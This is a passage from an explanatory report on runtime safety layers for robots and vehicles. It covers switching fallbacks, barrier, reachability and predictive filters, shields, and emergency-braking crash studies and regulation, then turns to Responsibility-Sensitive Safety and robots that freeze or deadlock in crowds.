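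One way around this is to train a neural network to estimate V. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports tests of this on a real seven-jointed arm carrying a heavy load past an obstacle. The planner considered only motions that the learned function rated as safe, and 80 percent of its runs were safe, compared with 30 percent for an ordinary planner and 40 percent for a filter. The load was 7.5 kilograms, although the training had assumed 6.8, so the method tolerated a small error in the model. However, a learned estimate of V does not guarantee safety.

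A filter can also calculate only where the machine could go from its present state if the fallback controller took over. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022), in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, did this for two real quadrotors. The fallback acted like springs and dampers that held the aircraft one metre apart horizontally and vertically. The filter predicted up to a second of this motion, enclosed the possible outcomes in a box, and checked the box's corners. It changed the primary controller's commands only as much as needed to keep the fallback usable.

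The researchers commanded both quadrotors to fly to the same point, and the filter kept them apart. It ran 100 times a second on a small onboard computer, and its calculations usually took about three milliseconds. The two aircraft, confined to a vertical plane, needed eight variables, so the box had 2⁸, or 256, corners. By my count, a third aircraft in the same model would add five variables and raise the number of corners to 8,192.

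The flight shows that the calculation is fast enough, but it is much weaker evidence that the filter can handle wind. The filter allowed for unexpected accelerations of at most 0.0001 metres per second squared vertically and even less horizontally, which a slight draught could exceed.

### Keeping a safe plan at every step

A predictive filter plans a short series of commands instead of checking only the next one. The first command must be as close as possible to the primary controller's, and the whole plan must stay within the limits and end in a state known to be safe. As in Black-Box Simplex, the machine carries out the first command and keeps the rest of the plan in case the next planning attempt fails. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, which accepts or rejects the primary controller's command whole, a predictive filter can adjust it.

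Suppose the vehicle is 11.2 metres from the wall, travelling at 10 metres per second, and its primary controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared for the next 0.1 seconds. After that it could no longer stop in time, so a switching layer would start braking now. A predictive filter that plans to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake fully calculates that 0.97 metres per second squared is still safe, and reduces the commanded acceleration to that value.

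Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested a predictive filter on a small real drone. The drone had to follow a figure of eight whose ends lay outside the permitted area, and the filter planned 0.4 seconds ahead. A controller trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for breaking the limits scored 263.5 out of 375 for following the path. One trained with the filter scored 316.1, but one trained with only the penalty scored 311.7, so most of the gain didn't require the filter during training.

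The same drone also shows how a guarantee can weaken in practice. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how far its real motion departed from the model, and the largest error was about two and a half times what the filter allowed for. They chose the smaller allowance because the measurements included many outliers. That choice probably made the filter less restrictive, but its proof does not cover errors larger than the allowance.

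*Shield-Loco* (2026) applies a predictive filter to the footsteps of a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. When the original plan would have put a foot on an object, the filter moved the foot to a gap between objects. With a horizon of eight planning steps, it detected problems sooner and made milder corrections than with a shorter horizon. The robot completed all its runs. The optimisation ran on a separate computer connected by cable, while a learned walking controller, updating 50 times a second, kept the robot balanced even when a new plan arrived late.

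*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that filters relying on one backup manoeuvre evaluate the primary controller's command only by whether the backup could safely take over afterwards. They can therefore reject safe commands. For example, if a car is about to steer safely around a fallen branch but its backup can only brake, the filter will reject the swerve when the branch is too close for braking.

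### Shields that enforce a rule

A *shield* is a safety layer for reinforcement learning that blocks any action that would break a logical rule. It suits machines that choose from a short list of actions, such as "go to the next aisle" or "wait".

Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge for every move and every turn spent waiting, and it must never run out of charge away from its charger. If it is four moves from the charger with five units left, the shield blocks a move farther away, because the robot would then be five moves away with four units. It may wait once, and after that it has to head back.

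A shield that blocked only the action that empties the battery would act too late. The robot would eventually be several moves from the charger with one unit of charge left and no permitted action. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal condition that rules this out. A shield is *non-blocking* if every action it permits leads, whatever the environment does, to a state in which it still permits at least one action.

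A computer can find these states by elimination. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes any state from which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. A warehouse with 1,000 floor positions and 101 charge levels has 101,000 states, and a laptop can check all of them.

Although the theory of shields is well studied, researchers have applied it to few learning systems, partly because shields are hard to connect to existing training software, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper provides tools for connecting them. For now, the evidence for shields comes more from proofs than from trials with real machines.

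### Training with a safety layer and then removing it

A controller trained beneath a safety layer never experiences the consequences of its worst commands. It may therefore learn to depend on the layer, as some of the networks in the Neural Simplex experiments did. Three groups measured this in simulation by testing the same controllers with the layer on and off:

| Task and score | How the controller was trained | Layer on | Layer off |
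|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing obstacles, success (Yang and colleagues) | Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Filter, with a penalty for corrections | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Drone path, score out of 250 (Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues) | Filter, with a small penalty | 214 | 31 |
| | Filter, with a penalty ten times larger | 211 | 211 |
| Spacecraft docking in 2D, success (Hamilton and colleagues) | Switching layer only | 92% | 34% |
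| | Switching layer, with a penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking in 3D, success (Hamilton and colleagues) | Switching layer, with a penalty | 89% | 92% |

In the obstacle task, the controller trained with the filter but no penalty for being corrected did worse after the filter was removed than the one trained without a filter, which succeeded 51.4 percent of the time. Penalising the controller for each correction helps a good deal, because it trains the controller to propose safe commands itself. A controller can still score well and be unsafe. The heavily penalised drone scored 211 with or without the filter, yet every drone controller broke the limits when it flew without the filter. In the obstacle task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent even for the controller trained with the penalty.

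Yang and colleagues nevertheless ran their method without a filter on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, arguing that noisy sensors make a filter hard to run on such a robot. The robot avoided obstacles when they commanded it to walk into them, and climbed 30-centimetre steps that a controller trained without their method could not. The demonstrations are impressive, but without a filter, nothing checks the network's commands.

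Chance also affects whether a controller comes to depend on the safety layer. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers, repeating each arrangement with ten random starting points. Some controllers came to depend on the layer while others with identical settings did not, so an engineer who plans to remove the layer would have to test each trained controller separately. On a simple pendulum task, removing the layer made no difference. They found less dependence with layers that switch at the last moment than with filters, probably because a switching layer leaves the controller more freedom to explore.

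Adding a filter after training can also reduce performance. A controller that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained without a filter scored 222 on its own but only 200 once they added one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and running a controller with the same filter need not reduce the performance the controller can eventually reach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in both stages as critical, because the controller learns tactics that avoid needless overrides.

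The sensible course is to train with the filter, penalise corrections, and leave the filter on after training. Tests with it off are still useful because they show how much the machine depends on it.

### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee holds only if the model of the machine is correct, or at least if its errors stay within a stated bound. Hsu and colleagues distinguish filters that tolerate every disturbance within such a bound from those that only keep the probability of failure low. Neither kind guarantees safety under a disturbance that its designer left out, such as ice on the floor.

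The filter also needs measurements of the machine's state. In both drone experiments, cameras around the room measured the aircraft's position, which is rarely possible outdoors. A designer can allow for a known measurement error by subtracting it from the measured distance. If the wall sensor may read up to one metre too far, then at a reading of 14 metres the filter should use 13, which raises the minimum braking from 3 to 3.5 metres per second squared. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that treats space the sensors have not yet covered as occupied, so the robot may move only if it can stop within space it has already found to be free.

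Finally, the motors and brakes need enough power to carry out the correction. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that a barrier filter's optimisation may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the actuators' limits. For machines with linear equations of motion, they give tests that designers can use to find out in advance where a solution exists. Designers of other machines need a rule for what happens when there is none. The filter on the two quadrotors hands over to its fallback controller, so even a system that corrects commands may need a controller that can take over.

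### Choosing a switch, a filter or a shield

| Layer | Machines it suits | Computing while running | What engineers have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a fallback | Those with a reliable emergency manoeuvre | Very little, unless it simulates the manoeuvre | The fallback and the trigger |
| Barrier filter | Those with simple, well-understood motion | A small optimisation, often under a millisecond | That h is valid and a safe command always exists |
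| Filter from a reachability grid | Those with up to about six variables | A table lookup, after a long calculation in advance | The model and the grid |
| Predictive filter | Those with many variables or changing limits | Planning a series of commands at every step | The model, the final safe state and the response to a late plan |
| Shield | Those with a countable list of states and actions | A table lookup | The rule and the list of states |

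If stopping is harmless and interventions are rare, a switch is usually the best choice because it leaves engineers the least to check. It can also be designed to avoid triggering too early. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* uses barrier functions to decide when to switch. In simulated local power grids, the switch happened on average only a few control periods before an unsafe controller would have broken a limit.

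A filter is worth its extra complexity when interventions are frequent or a sudden takeover would itself be dangerous, as with a car in traffic or a robot that must keep its balance. The designer should then use the simplest filter that lets the machine do its work. For the vehicle and the wall, this filter is one line of arithmetic that an engineer can check by hand. A predictive filter also depends on an optimisation program that may run to thousands of lines, and a fault in it could send a wrong command to the motors.

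A warehouse robot could reasonably use a shield to restrict which aisles it enters based on its remaining charge, a barrier filter to limit its speed near shelves, and a switch to apply the brakes if the filter doesn't respond in time.

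## Automatic emergency braking under human drivers and automated driving

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the safety layer that most drivers already have. The driver is the primary controller, and a predicted collision triggers a fallback controller that does little except brake. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, defines AEB as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver is braking too gently. Millions of cars have had it for years, so researchers can judge it from crash records as well as proofs and laboratory tests.

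### From detection to full braking

A typical system goes through five steps.

1. Detect. A camera, a radar or both measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing.

2. Estimate the time to collision. This is the distance divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 62 mph, 50 metres behind a stationary truck, has 1.8 seconds left. If the truck is moving at 50 mph, the car has more than 9 seconds.

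3. Warn. The car sounds a chime and flashes a light. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as possible, the warning for a stationary obstacle has to come about 3.1 seconds before impact at 62 mph, when the obstacle is still 85 metres away.

4. Brake partly. Braking at 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity) for 0.6 seconds takes only 4 mph off the car's speed, but the driver feels the jolt, and the full braking that follows needs about 5 metres less. If the alarm was false, little harm has been done.

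5. Brake fully. The computer applies the brakes as hard as the tyres allow.

AAA (2024), the American motoring organisation, describes the trigger as a set of risk parameters that an onboard computer checks continually. Manufacturers choose these parameters, so two cars with the same sensors may brake at different moments. Many systems also cancel the braking if the driver steers sharply or presses the accelerator hard, on the assumption that the driver has seen the obstacle and is acting to avoid it. A driver who panics and presses the accelerator instead of the brake can therefore cancel the braking by mistake.

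### The last moment to brake, and the last moment to steer

For a stationary obstacle, the latest braking point follows from the same arithmetic as the vehicle and the wall. If the brakes take a time t to respond and then slow the car at a rate a, a car travelling at speed v must start braking at

time before impact = t + v/2a

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 0.9 g, which a good car can manage on a dry road, the figures are:

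| | 25 mph | 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the delay | 3.4 m | 8.3 m |
| Braking distance | 7.1 m | 43.5 m |
| Distance at which to act | 10.4 m | 51.8 m |
| Time before impact | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The time needed to steer around an obstacle hardly depends on speed. Suppose the driver must move the car 2 metres sideways and swerves at 0.5 g, which is a hard swerve for an ordinary driver. The sideways movement takes √(2 × 2/4.9), or 0.9 seconds. Adding the same 0.3-second delay gives 1.2 seconds.

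At 25 mph, the driver's last chance to steer comes before the last chance to brake. The system can wait until a swerve would no longer work, and by then almost any braking is justified. At 62 mph, the last chance to brake comes first. To avoid the crash, the system has to brake 1.9 seconds before impact, when the driver still has about 0.7 seconds to begin a successful swerve. The system can't distinguish a driver who is asleep from one who is about to change lanes. With these figures, the two last chances coincide at about 36 mph.

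A designer could make the system wait to brake until steering can no longer avoid the obstacle. A car traveling at 62 mph would then hit the obstacle at about 40 mph, with more than 40 percent of its original kinetic energy. Braking earlier avoids the crash but also means braking for some drivers who had the situation under control. Much of the argument over regulation comes from this choice.

A system that assumes a dry road will brake too late on a wet one. If the tyres can deliver only 0.5 g of deceleration, the latest braking point at 62 mph moves from 1.9 to 3.1 seconds before impact.

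### What the crash records show

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car manufacturers share data with NHTSA and the research organisation MITRE analyses it. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. Cars whose AEB also detects pedestrians had 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with people on foot, on bicycles or in wheelchairs.

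A follow-up in November 2025, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same vehicles and police reports, which came from 16 states, to look at injuries. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Crashes counted | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Reduction in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
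| All | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all" means all crashes with at least a possible injury, because people often don't report the others to the police.

The reduction is smaller for the worst front-to-rear crashes than for moderate ones. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes may involve high speeds and impaired drivers, which these systems are not built to handle. The braking arithmetic is consistent with the explanation about speed. The systems also reduced crashes less for older drivers, in bad weather and in full-size pickups.

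The benefit for pedestrians is real but small, and one likely reason is that they can appear very late. Somebody who steps from behind a parked van one metre from the car's path, walking at 1.6 metres per second, is in front of the car after about 0.6 seconds. At 25 mph, the system has to act 0.9 seconds before impact to stop the car in time. If the car would have reached that spot just as the pedestrian did, emergency braking cuts the impact speed from 25 to about 17 mph. The collision is much milder, but it still counts in the top row of the table if it injures the pedestrian at all.

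### How PARTS made the comparison

Some cars spend far more time in traffic than others, so PARTS could not simply count crashes per car. It used *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates a group of cars' exposure to traffic by counting crashes of a kind that the equipment should not affect. PARTS counted crashes in which the car was hit from behind, because a car's own emergency braking should do little to stop another driver from running into it.

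Suppose that cars without AEB were hit from behind 1,000 times and ran into the car ahead 1,000 times, while cars with AEB were hit from behind 1,000 times and ran into the car ahead 510 times. The two groups seem to have met about the same amount of traffic, so PARTS would attribute the 49 percent reduction to AEB. PARTS then adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, the weather and the speed limit. It also reduced its estimates for model years from 2020 on, because so few of those cars lacked AEB that the effect of the system was hard to separate from the effect of being a newer car.

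The main gap is that the records show what equipment each car left the factory with, but not whether it was switched on. If 10 percent of drivers had switched AEB off and otherwise drove like everybody else, an average reduction of 49 percent would mean about 55 percent for those who left it on. So the study measures the effect of selling cars with AEB, which is what a regulator needs to know, but not how well the braking itself works, which an engineer might want to know. Every car with AEB in the study also had a forward collision warning, so it's impossible to tell from the figures whether the automatic braking or the warning prevented a crash.

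False activations could also bias the result, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may well be hit from behind, and PARTS used crashes of that kind as its neutral baseline. If AEB made them 5 percent more common, a measured reduction of 49 percent would correspond to a true one of about 47 percent, and the study would not count the extra crashes as a harm. PARTS cites earlier comparisons with miles driven that support its baseline. The bias is probably small relative to such a large effect, but the study is not evidence that false activations are harmless.

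None of this seriously weakens the main finding. A reduction of about half, across more than half a million front-to-rear crashes, is very strong evidence that a safety layer works.

### The American standard and the proposed delay

In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, persuaded 20 manufacturers to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their light vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2 December 2026), the manufacturers have now completed the last stage, which covered vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, such as heavy pickups and large vans.

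The pledge required only modest braking. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph and then hit the target would pass. IIHS says many current systems do far better.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a binding rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) set a compliance date of 1 September 2029. The standard, known as FMVSS 127, is much stricter than the pledge. As the National Law Review summarises it, a car must:

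- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph
- brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph
- brake automatically for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph
- detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness

Stopping a car from 62 mph removes nearly ten times as much kinetic energy as slowing it from 25 mph to 15 mph. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

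Manufacturers asked for changes to the rule, and in November 2024 NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected a mistake in one pedestrian test and refused the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' association, sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule that changes it, although the title of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the extension is already final. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures to check that a car can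 detect a fault in its own system and alert the driver.

NHTSA's stated reason is that 2025 models had trouble "consistently avoiding contact in high-speed and low-light scenarios" in preliminary tests. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it's unclear how far the cars fell short of the standard. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a trucking magazine, quotes another concern from the notice. Manufacturers settle their designs years ahead, and the agency fears that some models could become illegal to sell.

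The Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group notes that manufacturers had more than five years to comply, that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB, and that the government is hurrying to approve automated cars that depend on automatic braking. Manufacturers want the rule changed as well as delayed. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, describes their argument that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic and that, without substantial changes, cars would brake erratically and confuse their drivers.

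The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes systems that may meet only the pledge's low standard. At 62 mph a car has to brake while the driver could still steer, so a stricter standard will probably cause some unwanted braking, as the manufacturers warn. But their complaint is incomplete without measurements of how much. NHTSA is now asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, which seems right, though it would have been more useful to have that data before setting the first deadline.

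### When the car brakes for nothing

As with the warehouse robot, real hazards on the road are rare enough that false activations can outnumber correct ones. According to Land Line, truck drivers who commented on a possible rule for heavy vehicles reported sudden braking for the shadow of an overpass and for guardrails on a curve. NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still open in late November 2026.

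How long the braking lasts matters a great deal. Suppose two cars are travelling at 62 mph, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 0.9 g for only one second, the driver behind can brake moderately and still have about 12 metres to spare. If the front car keeps braking to a halt, the car behind hits it at a relative speed of about 30 mph, even if its driver also brakes at 0.9 g. An emergency braking system in the car behind, with its 0.3-second delay, would prevent that crash.

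Hyundai recalled vehicles over false activations in 2026, and so did Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks. A recall shows that a fault is serious enough to fix, but it doesn't give the rate of false activations across all cars. Complaints don't give it either, since most drivers who experience a false activation never report it.

Sudden braking can also come from the primary controller. NHTSA investigated complaints of Teslas braking unexpectedly, but later closed the inquiry and said that it did not concern emergency braking. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can brake for an obstacle that isn't there. This feels much the same to a driver as a false emergency stop, but the remedy differs. If the cruise control is at fault, making the emergency trigger less sensitive would reduce protection without stopping the unwanted braking.

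Automatic braking is harder to design for heavy trucks because the right way to stop depends on the load. Lewie Pugh, of the truckers' association OOIDA, told a House committee in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid has to stop quite differently from a trailer full of paper towels. A truck's fallback controller therefore needs either some information about the load or a braking rate that suits the worst load.

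### The same reflex beneath an automated driver

An automated car has no human driver to warn, so it doesn't need the chime or the 1.5 seconds of reaction time. Automatic braking is still useful because the driving software can miss an obstacle or plan badly, and a separate, simpler path from sensor to brake can catch some of those errors. The *Waymo Safety Report* (2021) describes independent collision-avoidance systems that scan the road near the car and can slow or stop it if the main system does not respond. Perception Simplex, the lidar detector that ran beneath a learned driving system, is a research version of the same idea.

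A company that adds its own driving software to an ordinary car could keep the manufacturer's AEB as this second path, but the two systems may interfere with each other. In 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in AEB while its software was driving.

Deliberate swerves are hard for an emergency braking system to handle. A sharp turn of the wheel by a human driver is fairly good evidence that the driver has noticed the obstacle, so the system can give way. It is weaker evidence when software is steering, because the software may be faulty. But braking during a swerve can also be dangerous, because braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can deliver 0.9 g in total and the brakes use 0.8 g, only about 0.4 g is left for steering (the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle).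 Hard braking in the middle of a good swerve could therefore cause the crash that the swerve would have avoided.

One solution is for the planner to send the layer its intended path. The layer checks that path against its own detections and brakes only if something is in the way. It doesn't have to rely on the planner's perception of the road, but it must check that the car is following the path. This gives engineers more code to verify than a plain time-to-collision trigger would.

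### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Time to collision also doesn't capture the risk of following too closely. If two cars are travelling ten metres apart at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. Yet if the front car brakes hard, the one behind may be unable to stop in time.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, of the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules that covers this case in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known part is a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car:

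d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The first three terms are the distance at which the vehicle heading for a wall had to switch to its fallback controller, with the response time in place of the decision period. The last term, which the wall example didn't need, subtracts the distance the front car travels while it stops.

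Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, or 56 mph. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 5. The front car can brake at 8. The rear car covers 12.75 metres while responding and 67.6 metres while braking, 80.35 metres in all. The front car stops in 39.06 metres. The safe distance is the difference, about 41 metres, which the rear car covers in 1.65 seconds at its initial speed.

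If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must respond within time ρ and brake at b or harder until the gap is large enough again. A safety layer can enforce this rule beneath any planner, because the layer needs only the two cars' speeds and the gap between them. Other RSS rules cover sideways distances, right of way and places where a pedestrian may be hidden from view.

If every car follows the rules and the assumed braking rates are right, no car runs into the one ahead. The second condition is the weak one, because the distance depends heavily on how hard the front car can brake:

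| Front car's hardest braking | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 8 m/s² | 41 m | 1.7 s |
| 10 m/s² | 49 m | 2.0 s |
| Stops dead | 80 m | 3.2 s |

A car that runs into an overturned truck stops almost instantly. In the worked case, an automated car following 41 metres behind it would hit it at about 29 mph, even if it braked at 0.9 g after its response time. Under RSS, the automated car would not be at fault, because the car in front stopped harder than the rule assumes. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't protect the passengers. A gap of 80 metres would protect them, but other drivers would keep moving into it.

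The rule applies again each time another car moves into the gap. If a car merges 20 metres ahead at the same speed, emergency braking based on time to collision does not activate. RSS, with the numbers above, requires the automated car to brake at 5 metres per second squared for about three-quarters of a second, slowing it by about 8 mph, whereas most human drivers would only ease off the accelerator.

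## Keeping the layer from stopping useful work

A safety layer can work perfectly and still make a robot useless, because standing still satisfies almost every limit a designer might set. A warehouse robot that never moves, for example, won't hit anybody. A proof of safety does not establish *liveness*, which means that the system eventually gets its task done, so the designer has to check liveness separately.

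### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe what they call the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

One cause is that planners usually predict each pedestrian separately, with an uncertainty that grows the further ahead they look. For example, suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide is driving down the middle of a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people, also 0.5 metres wide, are walking towards it, each 1 metre from a wall. The robot knows their sideways positions to within 0.1 metres now, and this uncertainty grows by 0.2 metres every second:

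| Seconds ahead | Uncertainty to either side | Width each walker might occupy | Free gap in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 m | 0.7 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 | 0.3 m | 1.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 1.9 m | 0.1 m |
| 4 | 0.9 m | 2.3 m | None |

If the walkers are 8 metres away and the distance is shrinking by 2 metres per second, they will meet the robot in four seconds. The space they might occupy by then covers the corridor from wall to wall, so the robot stops, even though the actual gap between the walkers is 1.5 metres, three times the robot's width.

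With only two walkers, the robot loses a few seconds, because the predicted gap is wide enough again once they are within 4 metres. But if another pair follows every 4 metres, a robot that moves only if its path will be clear for the next four seconds will never set off.

Better predictions would solve the problem in this corridor, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even a robot that knew everybody's path exactly would freeze in a dense enough crowd. If four people walk abreast down the same corridor, one metre apart, the gaps between them are 0.5 metres wide. A robot that must keep 10 centimetres clear on each side needs 0.7 metres, so it finds no path. Real people would make room, and the two in the middle would only have to move 10 centimetres each, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take this into account. In one of Trautman's trials,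 the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of everybody's way.

### Predicting that people will make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. Their method considers many possible sets of paths, one path for each person and one for the robot. It starts with the probability of each path on its own. Then, for every pair and every moment, it multiplies the result by

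1 − α exp(−d/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. If two paths collide, d is zero and the factor is 1 − α, so with α close to 1 that set of paths becomes very unlikely. When everybody is far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes almost nothing. The most likely set is usually one in which everybody shifts a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that set, measures again and repeats the calculation.

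Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this at lunchtime in a Caltech cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). The robot had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. They attempted about 800 runs over three months and completed 488.

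An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was trying to avoid a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

| What steered the robot | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that predicted each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Planner that expected people to make room | 89 | 28% |
| The same, with a model of where people were heading | 108 | 19% |
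| A person with a remote control | 85 | None |

The researchers also tried a simple reactive planner, which drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that seemed safe, up to 0.3 metres per second. It had no unsafe runs, but it stopped making progress when the crowd exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, the other planners consistently failed too.

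The table exaggerates the benefit of expecting cooperation, because the planner in the first row did more of its runs in dense crowds. With the same mix of densities, about 32 percent of the third planner's runs would have been unsafe, which is still half the first planner's rate. The operator's presence probably also affected how people behaved.

All this relies on people giving way, and some won't. Somebody reading a phone may walk straight on, and a small child may run towards the robot. Trautman and colleagues accept that their model of people is presumably wrong. But the robot replans constantly, and when a collision is imminent it stops driving forward and turns on the spot to look for another path. It kept doing this when one diner repeatedly stepped in front of it to see what would happen.

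The robot can also safely misjudge what people will do, unlike a car at 25 miles per hour, because it needs only half a second and about 8 centimetres to stop from 0.3 metres per second. Assuming that people will cooperate is therefore reasonable in a planner, which chooses the route, but that assumption should not shorten the stopping distance that the safety layer enforces.

Sometimes the robot can ask people for help. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier robots that asked for help entering a room or for permission to pass between two people who were talking. Asking also shows people that the robot is trying to move. Trautman and colleagues found that a completely stopped robot is hard to interpret, because it may be waiting or switched off.

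### When the goal and the obstacle cancel out

A safety filter can stall a robot even in a room that is empty except for a pillar. If the goal lies directly behind the pillar, the primary controller drives the robot straight toward the pillar, and the filter stops it by removing the whole command. The controller keeps sending the same command, so the robot stays there indefinitely. Engineers call this a *deadlock*.

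A small push is enough to free a robot stuck behind a round pillar. If the filter keeps the robot 1 metre from the pillar's centre and the robot is one degree off the line from that centre to a distant goal, a command of 0.5 metres per second leaves 9 millimetres per second of sideways motion. The robot speeds up as it slides around the pillar and draws level with it after about nine and a half seconds. A wide, flat wall is worse because the robot slides along it to the point opposite the goal, and slides back there if somebody pushes it sideways. The robot then needs a planner that can send it around the end of the wall.

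Two robots that meet head-on in a narrow aisle can block each other because each stops for the other. *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (2025) studies robots that stop whenever they detect a neighbour ahead. Random turns free them from jams but make their routes less efficient.

A tie-breaking rule wastes less movement. If both robots always keep to the right, they don't need to communicate, but the aisle has to be wide enough for two. In a single-width aisle, the robot with the lower serial number could go first while the other backs out, provided they can exchange numbers. If they can't communicate, each can wait a random time before trying again. With four equally likely waiting times, they tie a quarter of the time, and they tie three times in a row about 1.6 percent of the time. The safety layer stays active under all of these rules, so a robot that misjudges its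 turn still stops.

### Chattering, and how to hand control back

A layer that switches between two controllers can switch too often. Suppose a robot stops when a person is within 1 metre and restarts when the person is farther away. If the person stands 1 metre away and the sensor's readings vary by 2 centimetres, the robot may start and stop several times a second. This is called *chattering*. It wears out the brakes and makes the robot's movements hard to predict.

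The pendulum and rover controllers avoided this with a stricter condition for handing control back, which engineers call *hysteresis*. If the robot restarts only at 1.2 metres, a 2-centimetre error can't make it chatter. But the gap shouldn't be too large, because with a restart distance of 3 metres, one person working nearby could keep the robot still for hours.

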